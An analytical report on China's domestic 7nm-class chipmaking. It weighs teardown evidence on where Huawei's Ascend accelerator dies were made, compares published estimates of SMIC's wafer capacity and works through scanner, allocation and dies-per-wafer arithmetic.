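# China's domestic 7nm chip capacity and what teardowns can show about where AI accelerator dies were made

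## What a 7nm AI accelerator is and why its place of manufacture is disputed

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running machine-learning models. The American company Nvidia sells the most powerful ones. Huawei, the leading designer in China, sells its accelerators under the name Ascend. Both companies design their chips and hire a foundry to manufacture them. US rules have barred Huawei from using its old foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, since September 2020. Huawei has kept selling accelerators, and for years most observers assumed that a Chinese foundry, SMIC, had taken over making them.

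Outsiders have two ways to check where Huawei's chips were made. They can estimate whether Chinese plants are able to process enough silicon wafers to supply the chips Huawei sells. Or they can do a teardown, which means buying a chip and opening it to look for physical traces of the foundry that made it. In October 2024, a teardown contradicted the common assumption, shared by Tom's Hardware among others, that SMIC made the Ascend 910B. The Canadian firm TechInsights had bought an accelerator card, ground down its processor and identified TSMC's technology inside, as heise online's *Surprise* reported.

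### From wafer to accelerator

A foundry builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. For each layer it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film through a mask, and etches away or deposits material where the pattern allows. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, put the number of these printing steps in SMIC's 7nm process at more than sixty, about forty of them critical. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangular dies, which a saw cuts apart.

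Some dies contain a fatal defect and are discarded, and the share that works is called the yield. A wafer produces fewer working dies when the dies are larger, because fewer fit on it and each is more likely to contain a defect. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for at most 106 of the 665 mm² computing dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, or about 500 phone processors of 140 mm². The number of working dies is lower in both cases, because the wafer's round edge cuts off some dies and others have defects.

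An accelerator's logic die, which does the computing, also needs fast memory close by. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers produce by stacking memory dies. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes estimates of AI chip production, the logic die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a plain slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which gives them thousands of short connections. The finished component is called a package. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several dies into one package.

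The Ascend 910C is an example of this. The first Ascend 910 had one compute die, a separate input/output die, four HBM stacks and two blank dies that only evened out the package. Huawei revised the compute die for the 910B. The 910C is essentially two 910Bs in one package, according to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* (2025). Epoch AI lists it with 128 GB of memory and two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Together the dies provide about 1,330 mm² of computing silicon, about 50% more than any single die could.

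An accelerator's logic dies, memory and assembly can each come from a different company, so one chip can have several places of manufacture. In 2025, TechInsights opened multiple samples of the 910C and concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies. It also found parts from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix in the same packages (Bloomberg Law, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). The dispute is mostly about the logic die, and "domestic die" here means a logic die from a plant in mainland China.

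A chip that is domestic in that sense can still depend on foreign technology. In September 2026 Huawei presented a new phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, as entirely free of American technology. But TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* reports that SMIC still prints its wafers on machines from the Dutch company ASML and still uses American equipment that it acquired before the US tightened its export rules in October 2022. Both statements can be true if Huawei is talking about the chip's parts and TechRadar about the tools used to make it.

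### What "7nm-class" means

The "7nm" in a 7nm chip names a generation of manufacturing, and no part of the chip has to measure 7 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a chip made with SMIC's newest process and found that its most closely packed wires repeat about every 32 nm (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*).

The class is defined by density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. Engineers usually calculate it from two standard circuits, a simple logic gate weighted at 60% and a storage element called a flip-flop weighted at 40%, so that differences between chip designs don't affect comparisons between foundries. On that measure, Ahmad and Wagner put SMIC's newest process at 113.4 million transistors per mm², just above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a late member of TSMC's 7nm family. Epoch AI gives about 224 million for N3P, the TSMC process that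 Nvidia's next chips will use.

The label is imprecise because outsiders supply the number. SMIC's own process names (N+1, N+2, N+3) don't include a nanometre figure, and no official SMIC roadmap mentions a 5nm or 6nm process. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2023 that N+3 would be a "5nm" process with more than 130 million transistors per mm². Its actual density was well below that, and TechInsights, in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), classed it as a scaled-up version of SMIC's 7nm technology, "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Epoch AI sometimes writes "5–7 nm-class", which is probably the fairest description.

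Density figures also depend on how transistors are counted. According to Epoch AI's reading of Huawei's published roadmap, the company's 2025 phone processor has 155 million transistors per mm², about a third more than Ahmad and Wagner's figure for the process used to make it. The roadmap figure rises to 238 million for 2026 because Huawei now bonds two dies face to face and counts the transistors in both against the area of one, though stacking makes neither die denser. Photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro suggest that its two dies come from different processes, N+3 for the computing circuits and N+2 for the cache memory, according to a Russian report, *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026).

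Equal density does not guarantee equal performance either. Ahmad and Wagner compared the fastest core of Huawei's Kirin 9030, an N+3 chip, with the low-power core in Apple's current processors. Apple's core did 20% more integer work while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to Huawei's core design and partly to SMIC's process, so the comparison does not measure the process alone.

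### How SMIC reaches it without EUV machines

The most advanced foundries print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Export bans have kept EUV machines out of China since their introduction. ASML is allowed to sell Chinese customers only older deep ultraviolet (DUV) systems, which use 193 nm light, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. In one exposure, a DUV machine can print lines that repeat roughly every 80 nm, but a 7nm-class chip needs them at half that spacing or less.

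Foundries close the gap with multi-patterning, which uses several rounds of processing to make one fine layer. In the most common version, the foundry prints temporary lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the side walls of the lines. It then dissolves the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls behind, so the pattern repeats at half the original spacing. Repeating the process with the walls as the starting lines halves the spacing again. Ahmad and Wagner worked out that SMIC uses this double round for the transistor fins of N+3, turning a printed pattern that repeats every 128 nm into one that repeats every 32 nm.

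The technique was already established when SMIC adopted it. Patel and colleagues note that TSMC built its first 7nm process in 2018 on the same family of ASML machines and ran it at very large volume with high yields. Going beyond 7nm this way is harder because each extra round of patterning adds steps that can go wrong, and successive patterns must line up to within a few nanometres. In 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that printing would cost 55% to 60% more for a 5nm process without EUV. Since printing makes up about 30% of the total, the whole wafer would cost around a fifth more, before counting the extra dies lost to defects. Tom's Hardware reports the same penalties in the actual N+3 process, which brought added complexity, higher cost and risk to yield.

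SMIC has developed three processes of this kind. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was already shipping chips made on the first, N+1. N+2 followed in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, the phone processor that marked Huawei's return to using its own chips. Patel and colleagues judged N+2 "a true 7nm process" by density. N+3 appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, which Huawei used in its Mate 80 phones. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, to use N+3 as well.

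The best-documented chips in that sequence are phone processors with dies of around 140 mm². They show that SMIC can make 7nm-class chips and sell them in volume, but not that it can make dies four or five times that size in the numbers an accelerator business needs. Huawei seems to have doubted that it could. The Ascend 950 uses two logic dies of about 400 mm², while the 910C used two of 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei likely made this change because it now depends much more on SMIC and wanted dies small enough to yield well there.

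### The companies and the people who check on them

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, designs both the Kirin phone processors and the Ascend accelerators. SMIC manufactures chips for Huawei and many others. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, calls SMIC China's only 7nm-class foundry. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's limited 7nm capacity as the most immediate constraint on China's effort to replace Nvidia.

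SMIC may not be the only Chinese foundry making 7nm chips for long. Ahmad and Wagner report that it is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group, through Hua Hong's unit Huali (also known as HLMC), on the government's instructions and against SMIC's own preference. They offer no documents for this, but if they are right, an estimate that counts only SMIC's plants will eventually miss some of the supply.

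Most of the physical evidence comes from two firms. TechInsights, based in Ottawa, sells teardown reports to subscribers and releases only short conclusions to the public. SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Ahmad and Wagner work, published the first report from its own teardown laboratory in June 2026 and criticized TechInsights as complacent in the same article. Both firms have a commercial interest in their findings, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the measurements. Their agreement that the Kirin 9030 was made on SMIC's N+3 process is more credible because they are competitors with reason to expose each other's mistakes. Kurnal, a third source, publishes annotated photographs of dies. Epoch AI models chip supply and does no teardowns.

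### The 2020 cut-off and the three origins of a die

Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until the United States imposed trade restrictions, which Taiwan supports. It was the only buyer of TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, one of the first customers for the 5nm generation that followed. TSMC says it has shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020, and Huawei agrees that the two have done no business since then. Huawei also denies ever having put the Ascend 910B on the market, although Chinese cloud companies have reportedly bought systems containing it since 2022.

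A 7nm-class logic die in a recent Huawei accelerator could have one of three origins. It could be domestic, made in a Chinese plant, which in practice has meant SMIC. It could be stockpiled, meaning Huawei lawfully bought a foreign-made die before the cut-off and used it later. Or it could be diverted, meaning someone obtained a foreign-made die in breach of the export controls, for instance by ordering through a front customer. The press often calls diverted dies smuggled.

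Each was plausible when TechInsights published its finding on the 910B. Huawei had reportedly stockpiled billions of euros' worth of chips in 2020, and at the end of 2023 it launched a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a processor that TSMC had made in 2020. Diversion was compatible with TSMC's denial because another customer would have ordered the diverted dies. Heise online also raised the possibility that SMIC had copied TSMC so closely that analysts could no longer tell their chips apart, which would have made teardowns nearly useless as evidence of where a die was made.

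TSMC later ruled out that last possibility, at least for this die. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC responded to the 910C findings by saying that the chip contained the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since halted production and sales. Epoch AI holds that Huawei got such dies in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo, which would make them diverted. A teardown alone could not have shown whether the dies were stockpiled or diverted, because both kinds come from the same TSMC plants and can be told apart only by a date or a paper trail.

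One package can also contain parts made in different places. The US controls on HBM came more than four years after the ban on TSMC's logic dies, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei and other Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months before the controls took effect. A 910C that Huawei sells as a Chinese product may therefore contain diverted logic dies and stockpiled memory.

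Forecasts of China's AI computing power depend on whether most accelerator dies are foreign or domestic. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, and Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* cites a count of 572,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, against 678,000 from Nvidia in China. If the dies inside came from a finite foreign stock, these numbers partly reflect Huawei using up that stock, and output will fall when it runs out unless SMIC can fill the gap. If the dies are domestic, output can grow as Chinese fabs expand. Judgements on export controls also depend on where the dies were made. Patel and colleagues declared the controls a failure in 2023 and expected SMIC to be making large AI dies within about two years. Two years later, the 910C samples that TechInsights opened held TSMC dies.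 This seems to be evidence that the controls on equipment worked, but it is weak, since Huawei would sensibly use up good foreign dies first whatever SMIC could do. It is also evidence against the policing of TSMC's customers. The MATCH Act, a US proposal that Xataka's *Huawei acelera su plan para diseñar chips sin depender de Occidente* describes, would press Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment further, which would slow domestic die production but do nothing about diverted foreign dies.

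## Estimating how many 7nm-class wafers China can process

Once Huawei's stock of foreign dies runs out, its output will depend on how many wafers Chinese foundries can process on their 7nm-class lines. Nobody outside those foundries knows the number. Estimates for the turn of 2025 to 2026 range from under 20,000 wafers a month to about 50,000. Part of that gap is real disagreement, and the rest comes from people using "capacity" to mean several different quantities.

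### Capacity, starts and allocation

Installed capacity is the number of wafers a plant could process each month if its machines ran as planned. Wafer starts are the number it feeds into the line. Starts fall below capacity when orders are short or the plant is new. In 2023, for instance, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to finish installing the lithography machines in its first 7nm plant by mid-2024, and then to need a few more quarters to reach full production. Allocation is the part of starts that goes to one customer or one kind of product, such as AI accelerators.

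To forecast accelerator output, we need to know what share of wafers goes to accelerators, but analysts mostly publish total capacity. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* shows how using capacity alone can mislead. It cites a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank, whose industry sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. Assuming a 20% yield, Wccftech concludes that SMIC could make 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month. Over a year that would be 4.8 million, six times the 800,000 Ascend units that Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in 2025. The calculation assumes that SMIC hit its target, ran every machine at the planned rate and used every wafer for Huawei's accelerators, leaving none for phones.

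One Morgan Stanley forecast covers all capacity at 7nm and below, and another covers only AI chips. *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025) reports that the bank expected total capacity to grow from 22,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 42,000 in 2026. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reports that the bank expects SMIC to manufacture at most 18,000 wafers a month for AI chips by 2027. The two forecasts are compatible if about 43% of the 2026 capacity goes to AI chips.

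Estimates also differ in smaller ways that add up. If a foundry grows steadily from 22,000 to 42,000 wafers a month over a year, it averages 32,000, so a year-end figure and an annual average can differ by 10,000 even when based on the same facts. Some estimates cover only SMIC, and others cover the whole country. "Advanced" can mean 7nm and below or also include 10nm.

### The published estimates side by side

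The newest figure for current output, under 20,000 wafers, comes from a February 2026 Nikkei Asia report, which KrASIA republished as *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Two people told Nikkei that China wanted to raise its output of relatively advanced chips from that level to 100,000 wafers within one to two years. One of them said the country had also set a target of a further 500,000 by 2030.

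The higher estimates are from 2025. China Daily (2025), citing the investment bank Jefferies, puts SMIC's production that year at nearly 50,000 wafers a month. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give 45,000 for the end of 2025 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and call it conservative. The figure for Huali, a unit of Hua Hong, comes from a Reuters report that Dawn published as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026).

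| Source | Published | Wafers per month | What the figure covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2023 | 30,000 at full production | SMIC's first 7nm plant | Count of lithography machines |
| Wccftech | Undated | 50,000 by end of 2025 | SMIC's target for 7nm | Industry sources of CSIS |
| China Daily | July 2025 | Nearly 50,000 in 2025 | SMIC, process not stated | Jefferies report |
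| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC capacity, 7nm and below | SemiAnalysis estimate |
| *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* | October 2025 | 22,000 in 2025; 42,000 in 2026 | Capacity, 7nm and below | Bank forecast |
| Zafar | Undated | At most 18,000 by 2027 | SMIC wafers for AI chips only | Bank forecast |
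| KrASIA | February 2026 | Under 20,000 now; 100,000 in one to two years; another 500,000 by 2030 | Whole country, "relatively advanced" chips | Two people; one for 2030 |
| Dawn | March 2026 | A few thousand by end of 2026 | Huali, 7nm | Two people |

Nikkei's text gives wafer numbers without saying whether they are monthly. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reads them as monthly, which must be right, because 20,000 a year would be fewer than 1,700 a month. The Tom's Hardware headline gives the 2030 target as a total of half a million a month, but Nikkei's source spoke of adding 500,000, which would bring the total to around 600,000. China Daily doesn't say which process the Jefferies figure covers. It almost certainly means the advanced lines, because SMIC's whole output is many times larger.

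One disagreement remains after accounting for differences in definition. Morgan Stanley's 22,000 for 2025 fits well with the under 20,000 that Nikkei's sources described in early 2026, but SemiAnalysis and Jefferies put SMIC at more than twice that level. Some of the gap may be between installed machines and working lines, since a plant with equipment for 45,000 wafers in December 2025 could still have been starting far fewer in February. Nikkei's figure rests on only two anonymous sources, but it seems the best available for actual output in early 2026 because they were describing the present, while the higher numbers were forecasts made months earlier or, in the CSIS case, a target.

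SMIC publishes no figure that would establish its 7nm capacity. An executive told Nikkei that the company avoids explicitly describing any of its facilities as "advanced". Its quarterly results give totals for the whole company. James reports that it shipped 2.9 million wafers in the second quarter of 2026, counted in 8-inch equivalents. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so that is about 430,000 wafers of 300 mm a month. Even the highest estimate of 7nm-class capacity for 2025 is less than an eighth of that monthly total.

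The analysts' public reports from 2026 don't provide a better number either. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) treats a doubling of SMIC's wafer capacity as a scenario and gives no figure in its public summary. Morgan Stanley now expects Chinese foundry capacity to meet "core sovereignty needs" around 2028, according to GMT8 Press' *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs*, which gives no wafer count for that level.

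SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, put world capacity for 7nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and expects 1.4 million in 2028, according to SMM's *Semiconductor capacity will exceed 10 million wafers by 2028*. Twenty thousand wafers a month is a little over 2% of the 2024 figure, and 45,000 is about 5%. China's 2030 target of around 600,000 looks like an aspiration, since it would equal more than 40% of the world capacity SEMI expects in 2028. The target of 100,000 seems more plausible, and one way to judge it is by the number of lithography machines it would require.

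### Counting lithography machines

The machine that projects a pattern onto the wafer is called a scanner. For the finest layers SMIC uses immersion scanners, the most capable DUV type, which print through a film of water. A 7nm-class wafer has to pass through them dozens of times, so the number of scanners limits the number of wafers:

wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × hours per month × uptime ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

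As an illustration with round numbers, 10 scanners that each expose 200 wafers an hour and run for 70% of a 720-hour month would make 1,008,000 exposures. At 35 exposures per wafer, that is enough for 28,800 wafers a month.

Patel and colleagues supplied better figures in 2023. They had heard that SMIC's first 7nm plant would have 15 immersion scanners from ASML. ASML claimed that its latest model could expose 330 wafers an hour, but Patel and colleagues halved this to 165, assuming that SMIC used twice the light dose and owned somewhat older models. They also assumed that all of the roughly 60 printing steps needed these scanners, although older machines can handle some of the less critical steps. They concluded that SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month.

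Their inputs actually give 29,700 wafers a month, and only if every scanner runs for all 720 hours. No plant manages that, because scanners need maintenance and sometimes wait for wafers. Assuming 70% uptime, the same 15 scanners support 20,800 wafers a month. The next table shows capacity for different numbers of exposures, with 15 scanners and 720 hours throughout.

| Immersion exposures per wafer | 165 an hour, 70% uptime | 165 an hour, 100% uptime | 330 an hour, 70% uptime |
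|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35,600 | 50,900 | 71,300 |
| 40 | 31,200 | 44,600 | 62,400 |
| 50 | 24,900 | 35,600 | 49,900 |
| 60 | 20,800 | 29,700 | 41,600 |

The same 15 machines could yield anything from about 21,000 to 71,000 wafers a month, depending on three inputs that SMIC does not disclose. The Chinese rumour of 50,000 for this plant, which Patel and colleagues first thought too high, is possible with 50 exposures and ASML's advertised speed. The most cautious combination gives a figure close to Morgan Stanley's 22,000 for 2025 and Nikkei's "under 20,000". This may be a coincidence, but the low estimates are about what one would expect if SMIC had its first 7nm plant running and little else. Reaching 45,000 requires either faster scanning or a good deal of production at other sites. Jefferies described SMIC expanding in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, and three people told Nikkei that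 SMIC was copying its Shanghai methods in its Beijing plants. The timing of volume production on those other lines could explain much of the gap between the estimates.

The same formula gives the number of scanners needed for a given output. At 165 wafers an hour, 70% uptime and 60 exposures per wafer, one scanner supports about 1,390 wafers a month, so 100,000 wafers a month would require 72 scanners and 600,000 would require more than 430. In 2023 ASML was building up to ship over 400 immersion scanners a year, with more than half of its capacity meant for Chinese fabs, according to Patel and colleagues. SMIC alone already had well over 30 for all its processes. As of September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 series, which is good enough for 7nm, to China and even to certain SMIC facilities. The supply of scanners therefore doesn't rule out 100,000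 wafers a month. Reaching 600,000 would take more than a full year of ASML's planned output of these machines, all used for 7nm-class production in China.

This method can produce an estimate that is too low or too high. SMIC can move scanners between 7nm and older processes, so a count for one plant soon goes out of date, which would usually make the estimate too low. Each additional patterning round also takes etching, deposition and measurement, and if the tools for those steps are scarcer than scanners, the real limit is lower than the formula suggests. CSIS's sources said SMIC needed etching, deposition and inspection equipment. Morgan Stanley thought in October 2025 that the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC had replaced the imported machines that used to limit advanced production. If so, scanners may now be the tighter limit.

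Wafer capacity also depends on which process SMIC uses. N+3 has finer features than N+2 and probably needs more exposures. If it needs 20% more, the same scanners can process a sixth fewer wafers. None of the published estimates includes an explanation of how this difference was handled.

### Spending, sales, satellites and informants

Equipment purchases can indicate a plant's capacity before it opens, because a foundry has to buy its machines first. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024, up 27% in a year, which made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. They first published that figure in the autumn, before the year was over. Trade records and toolmakers' accounts show roughly how much equipment China buys, but rarely what the buyer uses it for. In 2023 Patel's firm argued that SMIC was ordering tools "for 28nm" and using them for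 7nm, which is possible because most etching, deposition and cleaning equipment works for both.

Import data also don't show when machines will start processing wafers. Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment in the months between the announcement of an American restriction and the matching Japanese or Dutch one, if there is one. A surge in imports can therefore mean new capacity soon, or machines that sit in crates until a building is ready. Jefferies also described China as having reallocated machines to the domestic firms best able to use them, so an analyst who adds up purchases by company may credit a machine to a plant that no longer has it, or count it twice.

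Company results are more reliable than trade data because SMIC has to publish them, but they combine all its processes. SMIC reported record revenue of $3.19 billion and utilisation (the share of capacity in use) of 97.3% for the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Its second-quarter shipments and utilisation imply total capacity equivalent to about 460,000 300 mm wafers a month. If this didn't change much, only around 12,000 wafers a month of capacity stood idle across the company in the third quarter. If SMIC had 42,000 wafers a month of 7nm-class capacity by then, as Morgan Stanley forecast, at least 30,000 of it was in use, even if all the idle capacity was 7nm-class. However, SMIC decides when to count a new line as capacity, so lines that are still ramping up may be missing from the calculation entirely.

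Revenue gives another rough test if we assume a price for 7nm-class wafers, here $10,000 each. Wafers made up 95.9% of SMIC's revenue that quarter, or about $3.06 billion. If SMIC sold 60,000 7nm-class wafers a month, the SemiAnalysis figure for 2026, they would bring in $1.8 billion a quarter. That would leave about $1.26 billion for all its other wafers, or roughly $1,100 for each 300 mm wafer at the second quarter's volumes, half the company's present average. This seems too low for a foundry that is raising its prices. The Financial Times' industry sources, cited by James, put SMIC's 7nm prices 40% to 50% above TSMC's, and a higher price would leave even less revenue for the other wafers. So either SMIC was selling considerably fewer than 60,000 7nm-class wafers a month or it was charging much less than those sources believed. Sales of 20,000 a month would avoid this problem, because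 they would account for only a fifth of wafer revenue at the assumed price.

Those results don't show how much of the growth came from 7nm. According to AASTOCKS, Morgan Stanley attributed SMIC's strong guidance for the second quarter of 2026 to "robust expansion in advanced-node capacity", but also to a better product mix and higher prices for BCD chips, which manage electrical power. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the growth in that quarter came mostly from AI-related chips other than CPUs and GPUs. In November he gave a similar account of the third quarter, naming BCD chips, specialty memory and controllers, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. SMIC makes such parts mainly on older processes. The bank's inference may still be right, but the revenue total can't confirm it.

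Satellite images can confirm that a plant exists and show how fast it is growing. The size of the building, its power supply and its cooling equipment limit how much equipment it could run. The images do not show which machines the owner has installed, how many wafers pass through them or whether the process is 28nm or 7nm. An equipped building looks much like an empty one until it starts to draw power and give off heat. Images are therefore useful for finding unannounced plants but are poor evidence for wafer counts.

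The most direct figures come from people with inside knowledge. Their numbers can be right when every indirect method is wrong, but a reader can't check how they know, what they were counting or what they stood to gain. Officials who want to encourage investment, suppliers hoping for orders and American firms arguing for or against export controls all have reasons to prefer one number to another. The target of 100,000 comes from two people and the extra 500,000 from only one, though headlines may give them equal weight.

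### Plants outside SMIC

Almost every estimate so far is about SMIC, and that is reasonable for 2025. The likely second producer of 7nm chips is Huali.

Four people told Reuters that Huali was preparing a 7nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. Dawn reports that the research began in 2025 with support from Chinese toolmakers, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier, which had tested its equipment in Shenzhen. Three of the sources said that Huawei was also collaborating on the technology. Huali planned to produce a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 and more after that. The AI chip designer Biren, which lost access to TSMC after the United States blacklisted it in 2023, was already using the line for a tape-out, the first physical version of a design, made for testing.

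Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had obtained the process, how efficient it was or who had supplied the main equipment. SemiAnalysis later claimed that SMIC was licensing its processes to Hua Hong, which would explain how Hua Hong obtained it. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* had already called it plausible that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's process. It also suggested that the plant might be using older ASML scanners, since China's own lithography machines were then suitable only down to about 28nm. If so, Huali's growth depends on the same kind of machine as SMIC's, and a scanner that goes to one is unavailable to the other.

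Hua Hong's published numbers don't cover its 7nm output. TrendForce reports that the listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, is running at more than 100% utilisation, is buying Huali's Fab 5 and is planning a new line in Wuxi with a capacity of 55,000 wafers a month. Fab 5 makes chips at 40nm to 55nm, and the Wuxi line is for specialty processes. The 7nm work is at Fab 6, whose main business is 22nm and 28nm. Counting the Wuxi line's 55,000 wafers as 7nm capacity could overstate China's advanced capacity by more than a factor of two.

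The plants linked to Huawei are harder still to count. Nikkei names PengXinWei, which it describes as a key base for Huawei's research and pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies. It says the latter was founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city government, and aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm. CSIS's sources also listed SiEn, Pensun and a Huawei fab in Dongguan. In the autumn of 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei owned and operated several such plants, and cited reporting that their combined production could exceed SMIC's total by 2026.

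As far as anyone can tell, this has not happened. Nikkei described the southern Chinese plants in February 2026 as still gearing up, and James still described SMIC in August as the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7nm-class chips. But outsiders would struggle to tell if these accounts were wrong. The companies are private and publish no results, and Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of shell companies around Huawei. A pilot line, built to develop a process, might start a few hundred wafers a month or several thousand. The owners also have a legal reason to be vague. According to the CSIS account in Wccftech, SiEn and Pensun told American suppliers that their machines would only make chips less advanced than 14nm, which is part of why they could buy them lawfully. An owner that made that promise and now runs 7nm wafers is unlikely to publish the number.

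Huawei and SMIC work together on process technology, so wafers from a Huawei-owned plant that runs an SMIC process might be counted in an estimate of "SMIC's N+2 capacity", in a separate estimate for Huawei, in both or in neither. This doesn't affect a forecast of China's total as long as each plant is counted once, but readers can't check that if the forecast doesn't list the plants.

### Who gets the wafers

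A 7nm-class line makes phone processors and AI accelerators on the same machines, so each new order takes wafers away from other chips. Market prices partly determine which chip designers get capacity, but two people told Nikkei that the central and local governments also play key roles. Huawei has the greatest support, according to KrASIA, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip arm T-Head, Sugon and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. All of them have turned to domestic foundries as access to foreign ones has closed.

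Huawei's phone processors also compete with its Ascend accelerators for SMIC's capacity. A wafer of phone processors gives far more saleable chips than a wafer of accelerators. Patel and colleagues say this is why SMIC gave a relatively low share of its capacity to Ascend dies in 2025, and argue that Huawei could quickly raise that share. China's other phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still have their processors made at TSMC, so the country doesn't need Huawei to make phone chips at SMIC. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei has been getting its data-centre CPUs and network switches made at TSMC through shell companies, which would free more capacity at SMIC. In their baseline forecast, Ascend dies need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

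Customers' plans allow a rough estimate of wafer demand. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei intended to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Wccftech's arithmetic implies 16 working 910C dies per wafer. At that rate, 1.6 million dies would take about 8,300 wafers a month if SMIC made all of them, and the Ascend 950's smaller dies would take fewer. For phones, Epoch AI uses a 70% yield as an illustration, which gives around 350 working processors per wafer. Every ten million phones a year would then need about 2,400 wafers a month. Epoch AI says only that Huawei's phones ship in the tens of millions, but forty million a year would need about 9,500 wafers a month.

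SMIC's accounts give a loose upper limit on the phone share. Phones made up 14.3% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $440 million of wafer sales. At the assumed $10,000 a wafer, that is fewer than 15,000 wafers a month, even if every phone chip SMIC sold were a 7nm-class processor. The limit would be higher if the price per wafer were lower.

Cambricon wanted to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026 and depends on SMIC to produce them. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that any increase in Cambricon's allocation would force SMIC to rebalance its commitments to other strategically important customers. If each Cambricon accelerator used two dies as large as Huawei's, the target would take another 5,200 wafers a month. Adding this to the wafers needed for Huawei's accelerators and 40 million phones brings the total to about 23,000 a month.

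The total rests on too many assumptions to count as an estimate of capacity, but it does suggest why customers were short of wafers. If China had about 20,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026, two customers could have filled all of it, and Liang and Li counted 15 chipmakers seeking SMIC's 7nm capacity in July. If SMIC already had 45,000, the same two would have left about half of it free, and it would be harder to explain why so many companies were competing for it. This favours the lower estimates, although companies that fear a shortage tend to order more than they need.

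SMIC's management doesn't expect the pressure to ease soon. Demand from Chinese customers grew faster than demand from other customers in the third quarter of 2026, and Zhao said the company had shifted capacity to them. He also said the prevailing view in the industry was that there would be a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. He was speaking about the foundry business as a whole, but he expected computing chips to remain scarce even after the memory shortage ended.

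## Converting wafers into working dies and accelerators

If China starts 20,000 7nm-class wafers a month, close to the low estimate for early 2026, it could make from 250,000 to more than eight million accelerators a year. The number depends on how many dies fit on a wafer, how many of them work, and how many working dies survive assembly into a package.

### Dies per wafer

The standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer divides the wafer's area by the die's area, then subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off:

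dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² ÷ S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and S is the die's area in mm². The subtracted term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die of area S. For the 665 mm² logic die in the Ascend 910C, the formula gives 106.3 − 25.8, or 80 whole dies. For the Ascend 950's 400 mm² die, it gives 176.7 − 33.3, or 143. A wafer holds 459 phone processors of 137 mm² each. Compared with simply dividing the wafer's area by the die's area, losses at the edge reduce the count by 24% for the 910C's die and 11% for the phone processor.

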